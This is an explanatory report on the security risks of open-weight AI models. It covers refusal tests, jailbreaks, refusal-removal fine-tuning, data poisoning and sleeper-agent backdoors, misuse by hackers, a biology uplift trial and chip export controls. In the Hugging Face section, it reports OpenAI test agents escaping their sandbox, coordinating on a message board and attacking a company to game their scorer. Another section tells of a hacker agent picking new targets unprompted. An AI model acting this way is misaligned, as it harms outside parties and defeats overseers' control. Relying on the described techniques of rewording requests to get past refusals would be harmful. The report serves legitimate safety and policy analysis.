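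GLM-5.2 also answered more sensitive biology questions than the American models, and in more detail, though it answered fewer than the other Chinese models tested. CAISI measured whether the models complied and how much detail they gave, but not whether the answers were correct. The American models had their developers' outer filters switched on, while GLM-5.2 had none. The comparison therefore fairly reflects what users would encounter, but it exaggerates any difference in how well the developers trained their models to refuse.

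The safety non-profit SaferAI judged GLM-5.2 more harshly than CAISI did. According to The Next Web, the model refused none of SaferAI's hacking or biology tasks, whereas Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the hacking test on it. The results probably differ because the two evaluations used different tasks. Most of the refusals CAISI recorded were for requests that stated a harmful purpose, which a careful attacker would leave out.

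CAISI treats its results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model, because it used only prompts to try to get the model to comply and did not test versions modified to remove refusals.

Z.ai took more precautions with GLM-5.3. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that the company specifically trained the model to find software flaws and delayed publishing the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its controls. Baptista and Chen describe systems that screened risky requests and monitored the model's work, along with training to reject malicious tasks. People who download the weights get the effects of that training but not the screening and monitoring systems.

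In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) tested GLM-5.3's safeguards in simulated attacks. Simple techniques got past them between 64% and 100% of the time, but failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. The researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai and had an interest in this result, but it fits what CAISI and SaferAI found in the previous model.

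### Removing dangerous knowledge before training

Attackers cannot easily recover knowledge that a model never acquired, so O'Brien and colleagues tested whether developers could protect open models by removing text about dangerous biology from the pre-training data.

Their filter worked in two stages. A program first searched each document for terms on a list of suspicious words, such as "pathogen", and kept those with fewer than two, which were about 92% of the documents. A small language model, trained on nearly 200,000 labelled documents, then classified the remaining 8% by their meaning. The filtering took less than 1% of the computation used to train the final model. For their strictest filter, the researchers skipped the second stage and discarded every document with two or more of the listed terms.

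The researchers then trained several models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens each, with and without filtering. They tested the models with biology questions that experts had chosen as a harmless stand-in for weapons knowledge. The original test was easy to cheat, because always choosing the longest of the four options scored 46%. The researchers removed questions that other models could guess from the options alone, and added a version in which the model rated each answer without seeing the others. The filtered models did no better than chance on that version, while their general knowledge was unaffected.

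In the main test of whether an attacker could put the knowledge back, the researchers fine-tuned the models on 305 million tokens of the biology text for about 10,000 steps. The filtered models still substantially resisted relearning it. This was more than ten times as much training as earlier safeguards had withstood.

The attack was cheap, however. It took 17 hours on two H200 chips, which would cost about $70 at $2 per chip-hour. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who can afford 100 steps can probably afford thousands more. They expect suitable text to be harder to obtain than computing time. The data sets and tests for the harmless stand-in cost more than $200,000 to make, and dangerous material would require rarer expertise. If one group assembled such a collection and shared it, the material would become easier for everyone to obtain.

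Filtering also fails when someone supplies the missing information. On a test of 1,000 questions, the filtered models did well when the prompt included the relevant scientific abstract. An attacker could get the same effect by connecting a model to a search engine. O'Brien and colleagues point out that such an attacker could have found the information without the model, which limits how much the model adds. This limit is less reassuring if the attacker's main difficulty is understanding or combining many sources.

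Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model made it less able to use dangerous text in the prompt, so the two defences complement each other. But no model tested withstood an attack that combined fine-tuning with dangerous text in the prompt. Teaching models false information about biology showed no convincing benefit over filtering alone.

Filtering training data seems to work better against some dangers than others. Earlier studies found that models trained without toxic text were sometimes easier to manipulate. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise facts that appear in relatively few documents, but not for general tendencies such as rudeness or willingness to obey. If so, it will probably help less with hacking, which draws on ordinary programming skill that developers want their models to have.

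It is also uncertain whether the result holds for much larger models. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took more than 1,600 times as much computation to train as each of these experimental models. A model with better reasoning might work out some of the missing facts from the related science left in its training data.

### Testing the worst case before release

If users can change a model, testing only the published version will underestimate the danger. OpenAI therefore attacked its own open-weight model, gpt-oss, before releasing it in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) assumed an attacker with skilled staff and millions of dollars' worth of computing time, who could modify gpt-oss but not build an equivalent from scratch.

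The researchers first used reinforcement learning to reward the model for complying with unsafe requests. Its refusal rate fell to nearly 0% without any loss of general ability. They then tried to make it as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking. For biology, they trained it to search the web and gave it specialist data. For hacking, they trained it on 264 security challenges.

The biology training substantially raised the model's scores, partly because it no longer refused, but it beat o3, a closed OpenAI model, on only one of four internal tests, by a single point. In tests by the non-profit SecureBio, it performed about as well as o3 and three to five points better than DeepSeek-R1 with web access.

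The hacking training achieved little. Neither gpt-oss nor o3 could complete any of the simulated networks without hints. Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of professional-level challenges. An attacker searching published code for flaws could make that many attempts, but on a live network so many attempts would probably raise an alarm.

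OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's safety advisers judged that even these modified versions fell below its "High" capability level. In biology, a model reaches that level if it can give novices meaningful help in creating known threats.

OpenAI's test is a much better basis for a release decision than a count of refusals, but it has weaknesses. Wallace and colleagues did not fine-tune the competing open models, so they may have overestimated how much gpt-oss added. They may also have underestimated what an attacker could get out of gpt-oss, because they used fairly small data sets and simple tools and did not try restoring the documents that OpenAI had filtered out. The test also covers only the methods of 2025, and people can apply better methods later because the weights remain available.

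The test also produced a disappointing result for data filtering. OpenAI had cut the text from several biology-related data sets roughly in half, but gpt-oss did about as well on biology as o4-mini, a comparable model trained without that reduction. This is compatible with *Deep Ignorance*, whose filters tried to remove nearly all the relevant text, because a model can still learn a great deal from half of it.

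Later pre-release checks seem to have been narrower. Axios describes Z.ai's two-week delay as time to test and strengthen controls, which is different from trying to build the most harmful version of a model. The British and American institutes could run only some of their tests on Kimi K3 before its release. Like Petropoulos and colleagues, Wallace and colleagues worry that small advances could add up, and they advise developers to weigh absolute danger as well as marginal risk.

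### One flaw in many products

People who reuse a model also inherit its mistakes. Özcan and colleagues reported in July 2025 that the hub Hugging Face hosted more than 200,000 text-generation models. Five of the ten most downloaded were general-purpose models less than a year old. Developers adapt popular models like these for many products, and users may not know that these products depend on the same weights.

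If a company uses an open model to read and answer email, an attacker could send a message with hidden instructions to forward private files. Security researchers call this agent hijacking. CAISI found that none of 31 public hijacking attacks worked on GLM-5.2. The model also held out longer than other open models against a program that kept generating new attacks, though not as long as American closed models.

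With open weights, an attacker can search for a working attack on their own copy of a model for as long as they like, without a developer noticing the failed attempts. An attack that works on that copy may also work on other products built from the same model. Fine-tuning might happen to block the attack, but a product's developer cannot count on that.

Flaws in copied models are slow to repair because nobody can force an update. The original developer can publish a corrected model, but every company that has fine-tuned the old one must learn of the problem, download the new version, repeat its fine-tuning and test the result. Some will have lost the data or the staff they need. Others may have started from a copy of a copy and may never learn that their model is affected.

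### Malicious uploads

Some dangerous files on model hubs contain ordinary malicious software. Older formats for storing models can include program code that runs when someone opens the file. *Data Scientists Targeted by Malicious Hugging Face ML Models with Silent Backdoor* (2024), from the security company JFrog, reported about 100 harmful models on Hugging Face, including one that opened a connection that let an outsider control the user's computer. *Malicious ML models discovered on Hugging Face platform* (2025), from the security company ReversingLabs, described two uploads that had evaded the hub's scanner. Newer formats that store only numbers prevent this kind of attack, and scanners catch many of the attacks that remain.

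Scanners that look for harmful code do not detect harmful behaviour in a model's weights. The French company Mithril Security demonstrated this in *PoisonGPT* (2023). The company edited an open model to name Yuri Gagarin as the first person on the Moon, left its other answers almost unchanged, and uploaded it under a name one letter away from that of the real developer, EleutherAI. The edited model scored nearly the same as the original on a standard test, so a user who checked only its general performance would have found nothing wrong. Publicly documented attacks on model hubs have mostly used malicious code instead, but hidden behaviour is harder to discover, so the lack of known cases is weak evidence that there are none.

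### Poisoned training data

An attacker can plant a hidden behaviour in a model without editing its weights directly, by slipping text into the data that others use to train it. The behaviour is called a backdoor if it appears only when a particular word or phrase, the trigger, is present.

One might expect larger models to be safer, because a few bad documents make up a smaller share of their data. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found otherwise in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters and added documents in which a trigger phrase preceded nonsense. About 250 such documents were enough to make every size of model produce nonsense when it saw the trigger, although the largest model had trained on more than 20 times as much text as the smallest. For the largest model, the poisoned documents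 contained about 420,000 of 260 billion tokens:

$$\frac{420{,}000}{260 \times 10^{9}} \approx 0.00016\%$$

Anyone can put 250 documents on the web, but getting them into a developer's training data is harder because developers select and filter what they use. The behaviour tested in the experiment, producing nonsense, is also simple and does little harm. The experiment does not establish that 250 documents could teach a frontier model something more complicated, such as inserting subtle flaws into code.

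Diluting a suspect data set with clean examples may not help much, because Souly and colleagues found that the number of poisoned documents mattered more than their share of the data. Clean examples could conceivably even make a backdoor more selective, by teaching the model to behave normally when the trigger is absent. Dilution is therefore an unreliable defence for open developers, who routinely combine data from several sources.

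### Contributors who cannot be trusted

Decentralised training gives an attacker another way to attack a model, because the shared model absorbs changes that strangers submit. About 17 participants were active at once in the Covenant-72B run. If changes from that many participants were simply averaged, one who submitted a change 17 times the normal size would have as much influence as everyone together. Organisers can guard against this by limiting the size of each contribution, or by rejecting contributions that make the model worse.

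A patient attacker could instead train normally on data that includes a few poisoned documents. The resulting change would be normal in size, and the model would perform just as well on ordinary text, so testing its general performance would not reveal the attack. Covenant-72B was trained on 1.1 trillion tokens, or about 65 billion per participant if split equally among 17. The 420,000 poisoned tokens from the 2025 experiment would be less than 0.001% of one participant's share. However, that experiment used ordinary training, and averaging the attacker's changes with those of honest participants might weaken the backdoor.

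Organisers can reduce the risk by supplying the training data themselves and checking each participant's work by repeating a sample of it. But repeating work uses computing power, and a network that admits strangers has less to spare than a company with its own data centre. Vetting participants uses less, though it gives up some of the openness that motivates such projects.

### How well outsiders can find hidden flaws

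Supporters of openness reply that anyone can inspect an open model, whereas customers of a closed one have to trust its developer. There is good evidence that this access helps. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) trained a model to pursue a concealed goal and asked four teams to discover it. The three teams that had the model's weights and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only chat with the model, failed.

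Most people who download an open model are less able to find hidden behaviours than the successful teams were, because developers seldom publish the training data. The teams also knew there was something to find. Someone checking an ordinary download does not know whether the model has a hidden behaviour, what it would be or what would trigger it.

Trying every possible trigger is impractical. A model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens has $10^{15}$ possible sequences of just three tokens. Checking them all at a million per second would take more than 30 years, and a tester would still have to recognise the bad behaviour when it appeared.

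Further safety training does not reliably remove a backdoor either. In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger, Denison and colleagues (2024) trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert flaws when it gave the year as 2024. The behaviour survived standard safety training. Training the models against prompts that provoked bad behaviour taught some of them to recognise the real trigger more precisely, which made the backdoor harder to find.

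Looking inside the model may work better. In *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* (2024), Anthropic researchers measured the internal activity of those same models and could tell with high accuracy when one was about to misbehave. However, the researchers had planted the backdoors themselves, and a backdoor designed to avoid detection could look different inside the model.

Inspection can therefore catch malicious code fairly well and can sometimes expose hidden behaviour, but it cannot rule it out. Organisations that use open models can still limit what a backdoor could do. For example, if a model that answers email has no access to private files, a hidden instruction cannot make it send them.

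## Whether wider access helps attackers more than defenders

Attackers and defenders can download the same open-weight model, but they do not gain equally, because each side also has work the model cannot do. A hacker still has to find a victim who has not patched a software flaw, and someone planning a biological attack still needs a laboratory. Defenders have to install patches or manufacture vaccines.

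### Who has hacked with AI, and with which models

The best-documented attackers of 2025 and 2026 mostly used closed-weight models. HSToday's *Report Details How Cybercriminals Are Exploiting AI for Extortion, Fraud, and Ransomware* describes criminals who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, in an extortion campaign against at least 17 organisations. NDTV's *Chinese Hackers Use DeepSeek To Scale Up Cyberattacks, Researchers Say* reports that Chinese state-backed hackers used the same tool in September 2025 to attack 30 companies and agencies with little human involvement. CyberScoop (2026) lists later misuse of Claude, including a Russian-aligned spying campaign against more than 20 organisations.

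Uren recounts how a young man in Addis Ababa with little hacking skill used Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 to break into at least 14 companies. Investigators who obtained his files found that he gave vague instructions and let Claude look for weaknesses, write the attack code and collect the data. He told the models that he had permission to test the companies' security. In more than 1,000 sessions, GPT-5.2 flagged one request and Opus 4.5 flagged nine, and he got past every objection by rewording his request. Uren thinks the hacker could now do the same on his own computer with Qwen 3.6, an open-weight model. This is plausible, though nobody has tested it on this case.

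The role of open-weight models is harder to establish. Unit 42, the security company Palo Alto Networks' research team, studied a hacker in Zhuhai, China, whose AI agent accidentally published his working files online. He had connected DeepSeek to an open-source agent program and sent it instructions over Telegram. In one session in May 2026, the agent tried to exploit a flaw in one program, failed, and then looked for a more widely used target without being told to. It chose an automation tool with about 647,000 installations visible online, sampled around 100 of those in China and found three running a vulnerable version. It could not break into any of them because the forms it needed were behind a login. The hacker was more successful working manually, stealing data from three organisations and running commands on 11 other systems.

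NDTV also cites TeamT5, a Taiwanese research firm, which found that Chinese state-linked groups had more than doubled their attacks since they began using AI. The groups mostly used DeepSeek and other open models, although the researchers could not always identify the model. One group used Claude Code inside a Taiwanese technology company. TeamT5 had seen no attack that used Kimi K3, which it believes costs hackers too much to run. Attackers therefore do not necessarily choose the strongest open model.

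In another case, nobody outside the criminal group knows which model it used. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes the first case in which Google believes criminals used AI to develop an attack on a previously unknown flaw. The attack let someone who already had a valid password skip the second login check on a popular administration tool. Google inferred AI involvement from the code's textbook style and an invented severity score. It alerted the software's maker, and this warning may have prevented a mass attack.

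| Attackers | Model | Where the model ran |
|---|---|---|
| Extortionists, at least 17 organisations | Claude (closed) | Anthropic's service |
| Chinese state-backed group, 30 targets | Claude (closed) | Anthropic's service |
| Hacker in Addis Ababa, at least 14 companies | Claude and GPT-5.2 (closed) | The developers' services |
| Russian-aligned group, over 20 organisations | Claude (closed) | Anthropic's service |
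| Hacker in Zhuhai | DeepSeek (open) | DeepSeek's service |
| Groups tracked by TeamT5 | Mostly DeepSeek and other open models | Not reported |
| Criminals with the login flaw | Unknown | Unknown |

None of these attackers is known to have used a downloaded copy of a model. The Zhuhai hacker used a model with public weights, but he reached it through DeepSeek's own service, where the company could have filtered his requests or closed his account. OpenAI disabled an account that it believes he used. His case illustrates the risk of a developer running a service with weak safeguards, which would exist even if DeepSeek kept its weights private.

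However, the table is a poor guide to how often people misuse downloaded models, because the companies that run closed models publish records of misuse. Anthropic banned 832 accounts for malicious hacking in the year to March 2026, and nobody could compile such a list for models on private machines. The law firm Mishcon de Reya points out that skilled attackers may choose open models to avoid being watched, so Anthropic's data probably understates what the most capable attackers do. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that, within days of GLM-5.2's release, users of Russian-language hacking forums were discussing how to get around its refusals.

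Security researchers disagree about how much skill attackers still need. According to CyberScoop, Anthropic concluded that AI had removed the advantage state hackers once had over lone criminals. Jason Baker of GuidePoint Security told Axios that much of the AI-written attack code seen so far is poor, and that most criminals lack the skill to use AI on a large scale. The case in Addis Ababa supports Anthropic's view, at least for companies with weak defences, while the one in Zhuhai supports Baker's.

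Attackers have seldom needed the strongest models. Between December 2025 and August 2026, Anthropic (2026) disrupted misuse of Claude in seven areas. Only one case involved a Fable- or Mythos-class model, and the rest involved Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. GLM-5.2 matches Opus 4.6 on many hacking tasks, so a ban from Claude would now hinder many of these attackers less than it would have a year earlier.

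### Why attackers can move faster

A model can find a flaw within hours and can often suggest a repair just as quickly. Deploying the repair takes longer, because someone has to check that it does not break other software, schedule an interruption to the service and install the repair on every affected machine. Until then, an attacker needs only one unrepaired machine.

The 43 days that organisations typically take to fix a flaw attackers already exploit give a rough idea of the advantage. If half the remaining systems receive the repair every 43 days, the share still exposed after $t$ days is:

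$$S(t) = 2^{-t/43}$$

If defenders take a median of 43 days to repair a system, an attacker who needs 30 days to prepare would find 62% of systems still vulnerable, while one who uses AI to prepare in a day would find 98%. If defenders also used AI to cut the median to seven days, the slow attacker would find only 5% of systems vulnerable, but the fast one would still find 91%. Faster repair therefore protects much better against slow attackers than against those who strike on the first day. These figures assume a constant repair rate, whereas real organisations repair at varying rates and usually protect their most important systems first, but the difference would remain.

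Publishing a patch can help attackers, who can compare the old and new versions to find the flaw. Google saw a North Korean group, APT45, send thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse known flaws and check attack code against them.

Defenders have other advantages. If a company finds a flaw before releasing a program, it never has to fix that flaw on customers' machines. Google uses one AI agent, Big Sleep, to find flaws and another, CodeMender, to fix them. Defenders can also protect systems against flaws they do not know about. The login pages stopped the Zhuhai hacker's agent even though the software behind them was out of date.

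Wider access probably favours defenders where one company controls the code and can update it automatically, as with a web browser, but favours attackers where many small organisations have to install each fix themselves.

### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026 an intruder broke into the model hub Hugging Face. The company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that the intruder uploaded a data set that ran code on its servers, then stole credentials and moved through several internal systems over a weekend. The company could tell from the thousands of rapid actions that AI agents were responsible, but it did not know which model the agents used.

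Hugging Face's monitoring, which uses language models to sort alerts, detected the break-in. Staff then had to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events to work out what the intruder had done. They first sent the records to closed models, which *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* identifies as Claude Opus and Fable, but the providers' filters blocked the requests because the records contained real attack commands. The staff then ran GLM-5.2 on the company's own machines and finished in hours an analysis that usually takes days. This also kept the stolen credentials in the records inside the company.

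On 21 July, five days after Hugging Face disclosed the break-in, OpenAI announced that its own agents had caused it. OpenAI had been measuring the hacking ability of GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model, with some safeguards switched off. It intended to keep the agents off the internet, but they exploited a previously unknown flaw in an internal server that supplied them with software. They then found Hugging Face users' credentials exposed online, ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private collections of code. OpenAI detected suspicious activity on its own systems only on 19 July, six days after the break-in had ended.

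METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had communicated through an improvised message board, and that about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face. Many had tasks that were accidentally impossible, so they looked for ways to trick the automatic scorer into giving them better results. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked.

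This is strong evidence that a closed developer can harm outsiders without anyone stealing or publishing its weights. It provides little evidence about what criminals could do with an open model, because an unreleased model carried out most of the work and OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, more than most criminals could afford to run.

The defenders' experience led to a political argument. Fortune (2026) quotes David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's AI adviser, who wrote that "the guardrails actually impaired defensive security" and saw no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese models handle. Hugging Face, whose business depends on open models, made the narrower recommendation that companies have a capable model ready on their own machines before an attack. It added that this was not an argument against safety measures on hosted models.

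Hugging Face's conclusion fits the evidence better. A closed developer could let vetted security teams use its model to read the record of an attack, which is a different task from carrying one out. But this would still mean sending stolen credentials to another company, so the case for a local model remains even if filters improve. That case is weaker for smaller organisations, which may lack the chips and specialists that let Hugging Face run GLM-5.2 at short notice.

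Filters of this kind can let attackers through and block defenders. The hacker in Addis Ababa lied about his purpose and met almost no resistance, while a company investigating a real break-in could not get help. The two cases involved different models, and providers may have tightened their filters in between. Even so, a filter that checks only the text of a request has little evidence of who sent it.

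### A laboratory trial with novices

In biology, unlike in hacking, a model cannot do the practical work. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested how much difference a model makes to novices doing that work.

The researchers recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, who all had no more than two weeks' experience of the relevant techniques. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and any model from Anthropic, Google or OpenAI, with the developers' safety filters switched off. The other 76 could use the internet but no AI. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone in a real laboratory, in up to 39 four-hour sessions. They received training in safety and in using AI, but none in the tasks.

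The five tasks resembled stages in making a virus from its genetic sequence, with a harmless virus as a stand-in. The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks. Staff assessed the samples without knowing which group had produced them.

| Outcome | With AI | Internet only | P value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) | 0.759 |
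| Grew cells successfully | 68.8% | 55.3% | 0.059 |
| Grew cells successfully, regular attenders only | 79.7% | 62.5% | 0.025 |

Among all participants, the groups did not differ significantly on the core tasks or on any single task. The last row, which looks more favourable to AI, is less reliable than a comparison of the full groups because it excludes everyone who dropped out or missed too many sessions.

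AI seems to have helped people get started. The group with AI was ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. Hong and colleagues later combined all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The 95% credible interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI may have slightly reduced the chance of success or more than doubled it.

The participants' experience suggests why the effect was small. The models often gave wrong genetic sequences or recommended the wrong materials, and novices could not easily spot these errors. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, probably because videos show manual techniques. People who used AI more did no better at growing cells.

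The trial was less informative than its size suggests, because so few participants completed the core tasks. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of 18.8% in the internet group and 40.4% in the AI group. At the rates they observed, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The results make a very large benefit from mid-2025 models unlikely, but they cannot rule out a moderate one.

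Models help novices much more with tasks done on a computer than with laboratory work. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that access to AI multiplied novices' odds of a correct answer by about four, raising their accuracy from around 5% to more than 17%. A test of biological knowledge can therefore overstate what someone could achieve in a laboratory.

A real attacker would face obstacles that the trial removed. Hong and colleagues supplied the equipment and materials, and participants did not have to combine the tasks into one project. But an attacker today could use better models, practise for longer or already have some training. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case.

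### Developers' warnings and specialised biological models

Developers have become more cautious than the trial alone would suggest. In December 2025 OpenAI said it was treating its latest programming model, like its other recent models, as "High" in biology. Even the modified versions of gpt-oss had not reached that level. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026) lists biological research among the kinds of misuse that Anthropic detected and stopped.

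These judgements are consistent with the trial, because OpenAI has to choose safeguards before anyone can measure what people do with a new model, whereas Hong and colleagues measured what people had done with older ones. A closed developer loses fairly little by being cautious, since it can relax a filter that proves unnecessary. An open developer that includes too few safeguards cannot correct the mistake in copies people have already downloaded. CAISI rated GLM-5.2 as generally about as capable as GPT-5.2, and OpenAI protects its GPT-5 models with extra biological safeguards that a downloaded model would lack. General ability is an imperfect guide to biological ability, but the comparison is a good reason to repeat the trial with current open models.

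Specialised biological models raise a separate problem. Trained mainly on genetic sequences, protein structures and experimental results, they can predict how a change would affect a molecule or propose a new one. This reduces the number of designs an expert has to make and test. It helps a novice much less, because someone still has to judge the design and produce it.

That difference could narrow. Hong and colleagues mention Biomni Lab, a newer system for biologists that makes fewer errors in analysing sequences and planning experiments, the areas in which general models misled the trial's participants. If a general model can operate specialised ones and explain their results, people may benefit from tools they could not have used alone. Many specialised models are also small enough to fall below the compute thresholds in current laws, and academic groups often publish them.

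AI models that could help attackers design biological weapons also help researchers design drugs and vaccines. Defenders have to prove that a treatment is safe, manufacture it and deliver it to millions of people, whereas an attacker can ignore safety rules and needs to succeed only once. But attackers also depend on slow, difficult laboratory work, which currently limits them more than a shortage of designs does. Wider access would favour attackers more if automated laboratories removed the need for practical skill.

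### Armed groups

There is much less evidence about armed groups. UNIDIR's project on malicious groups, for example, starts from the question of how they could obtain AI, not from recorded cases of use. Armed groups were using converted commercial drones in combat years before today's language models existed. That record shows that they adapt civilian technology quickly, but not that they have adopted AI.

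*Addressing the Risks That Civilian AI Poses to International Peace and Security*, a SIPRI study by Boulanin, Palayer and Ovink (2025), separates known risks from speculative ones. One of its documented cases comes from Slovakia's 2023 election. Days before the vote, while the media were barred from covering the campaign, a fake recording spread in which a pro-European candidate seemed to discuss rigging the election. He lost, but whether the recording changed the result is disputed, and nobody has firmly established that Russia was involved. The case, which does not involve an armed group, shows that AI can serve a political attack.

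The Next Web reports that Anthropic's cases had links to China, Russia, Iran and Yemen, and that some involved software for weapons. Those users relied on Claude, which is a closed model. A link to a country also does not identify an armed group. A United Nations report says that military AI systems are increasingly attractive to non-state groups, but this describes demand rather than use.

The argument is speculative beyond these cases, though some of it is plausible. An open model works without an internet connection or an account, so a group that companies refuse to serve could use one to translate propaganda or help plan operations. Object-recognition software could let a drone keep following a target after jamming cuts its radio link. But such software can be small and need little computing power, so limits on large language models would do little to prevent this use.

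National armies can use the same tools and have far more money, so wider access is unlikely to let an armed group defeat them. The danger is greater for civilians and poorly equipped forces, who may have no defence against even a simple drone.

### What would show that open access itself causes harm

Wider access has probably changed hacking the most, because a model can carry out almost every step of an attack and try again after a failure. In biology and armed conflict, people still have to obtain materials and build things. The same physical limits slow the defence, because vaccines and anti-drone weapons have to be manufactured, whereas a software fix can be copied instantly. Because software can be fixed quickly, policy mistakes about hacking are easier to recover from than policy mistakes about biology, even though hacking has produced far more documented misuse.

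None of the evidence so far separates the effect of open access from the effect of better AI in general. TeamT5's finding that attacks doubled comes closest, but NDTV gives no totals or starting date. The groups might also have grown, or researchers might have got better at detecting their attacks.

The lag between closed and open models offers a way to test this. Suppose a closed model gains some hacking ability in January and an open model matches it in June. If successful attacks that need this ability increase in January, attackers are getting past the closed developer's safeguards. If they increase only in June, open access is the more likely cause. Researchers would also need a comparison group to allow for other changes:

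$$\text{effect of release} = (A_{\text{after}} - A_{\text{before}}) - (B_{\text{after}} - B_{\text{before}})$$

Here $A$ is the monthly number of successful attacks that the open model makes easier, and $B$ is the monthly number of similar attacks that it doesn't help with. If $A$ rises from 100 to 160 and $B$ from 100 to 130, the release accounts for about 30 of the 60 extra attacks a month in $A$. This assumes that both kinds of attack would have grown equally without the release.

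The case that wider access helps attackers would be stronger if investigators found downloaded models on seized computers, especially if the owner had switched to them after a closed-model provider shut down their account. The switch would show that open weights had let the owner get around a safeguard that had worked.

Biological attacks are so rare that counting them is of little use. Even if there has been no AI-assisted biological attack in the four years since ChatGPT appeared, that record is statistically compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.75 a year. A larger version of the trial by Hong and colleagues would reveal more. It could compare people using a current open model with its refusals removed, people using a closed model with its safeguards on, and people using only the internet. Each group would need roughly 320 people, about four times as many as in the original trial,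 to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling from the internet group's 6.6% success rate.

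## Which controls still work when development is dispersed

When development is dispersed, a control works only if it applies to something an attacker still has to obtain. Someone who downloads a strong open-weight model no longer needs its developer's permission or a large training cluster. They still need some chips, often a company to host the model and, for a biological attack, laboratory supplies.

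### Chips

Export controls apply when a chip is sold. A company needs a licence from the US Bureau of Industry and Security to ship advanced AI chips to certain countries. The controls most affect the few companies that train large models from scratch, because those companies need thousands of chips, and hardly affect people who adapt a finished model. The Stanford team that adapted an existing model to make s1 used 16 chips for 26 minutes, and most people outside the restricted countries can rent that many by the hour.

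The US government both loosened and tightened its export controls on AI chips in 2026. In January, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) began deciding licence applications for chips at the level of Nvidia's H200 case by case instead of presuming it would refuse them, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026). In May, BIS confirmed that a company with its headquarters or parent company in China needs a licence wherever it operates. *The U.S. is closing a loophole* (Tolomia, 2026) describes this as an attempt to stop Chinese companies from buying Nvidia's chips abroad.

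Two months later Michael Kratsios, the White House science director, accused Moonshot of getting around the controls. Stan quotes his claim that the company had acquired servers containing Nvidia's GB300 chips and had used others in Thailand, "likely to train its AI models". The United States bars sales of these chips to Chinese companies. Moonshot has not disclosed which chips it used to train Kimi K3, so outsiders cannot tell whether GB300s were among them.

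If the allegation is true, the controls failed to keep restricted chips from one of the strongest open developers, though they may have made the chips more expensive and harder to get. It would also suggest that Chinese chips were not yet a full substitute, because otherwise Moonshot would have had little reason to take the risk.

Chinese chips are already an alternative to American ones for running models. Feng (2026), in *Moonshot's Kimi K3 triggers debate over US bans*, reports that a computing platform using Huawei's Ascend 910C chips had been adapted to Kimi K3 by the day after Moonshot published the weights. Alibaba, which owns the newspaper that published the article, said its chips could also run the model. American chip controls therefore cannot prevent people in China from using Kimi K3.

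How far Huawei's chips can replace Nvidia's for AI training depends partly on how many good chips China can make. Chiu (2026), in *Washington's Overlooked Leverage Over China's Chip Ambitions*, judges that China's new immersion lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon, are not ready for production. Chiu adds that American and allied companies are speeding up China's progress by continuing to service equipment there. Controls on chipmaking equipment and its maintenance may therefore stay effective longer than controls on the chips themselves.

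### Tracking chips after the sale

A seller can lose track of a chip as soon as a customer resells it. A registry would record each chip's serial number and owner, and owners would have to report transfers. This needs no new technology, but a registry created today would initially lack the millions of chips already sold, and smugglers would not report transfers.

A location check could expose some false reports. A trusted server sends a chip a random number, the chip signs it with a secret key, and the server measures how long the reply takes. No signal travels faster than light, so a round trip of $t$ seconds puts an upper limit on the chip's distance $d$:

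$$d \le \frac{c \times t}{2}$$

Here $c$ is the speed of light, about 300,000 kilometres a second. If a chip answers a server in Singapore within ten milliseconds, it is at most 1,500 kilometres away, so it cannot be in Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres away. Slow networks can make a chip look farther away than it is, which would cause false alarms. A smuggler who extracted the secret key could answer from a different machine.

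The Chip Security Act, which US senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025, would require location checks on exported AI chips. In December 2025 Nvidia said it was building optional software that would let data-centre operators monitor their chips, including their location. The basic method is therefore close to ready, but optional software is of little use against an owner who wants to hide where the chips are. A location check also would not have revealed a Chinese company renting chips in Thailand, because the chips would have been where their owner said they were.

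Meters that count a chip's calculations would reveal more, but they are much further from use. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes a design with 10,000 small security blocks on each chip, which would stop the chip once it had used up an authorised allowance. Each block would need fewer than 40,000 transistors, so together they would take up about 0.5% of the transistors on an H100. No working prototype exists. The paper cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for development and another four years for enough of the new chips to come into use.

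The total is five and a half to eight years. If better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given ability by two-thirds a year, it would by then need 420 to 6,600 times less computation. Meters would therefore arrive too late to contain most of today's abilities, though they could still help verify a treaty on the largest training runs.

### Data centres and cloud services

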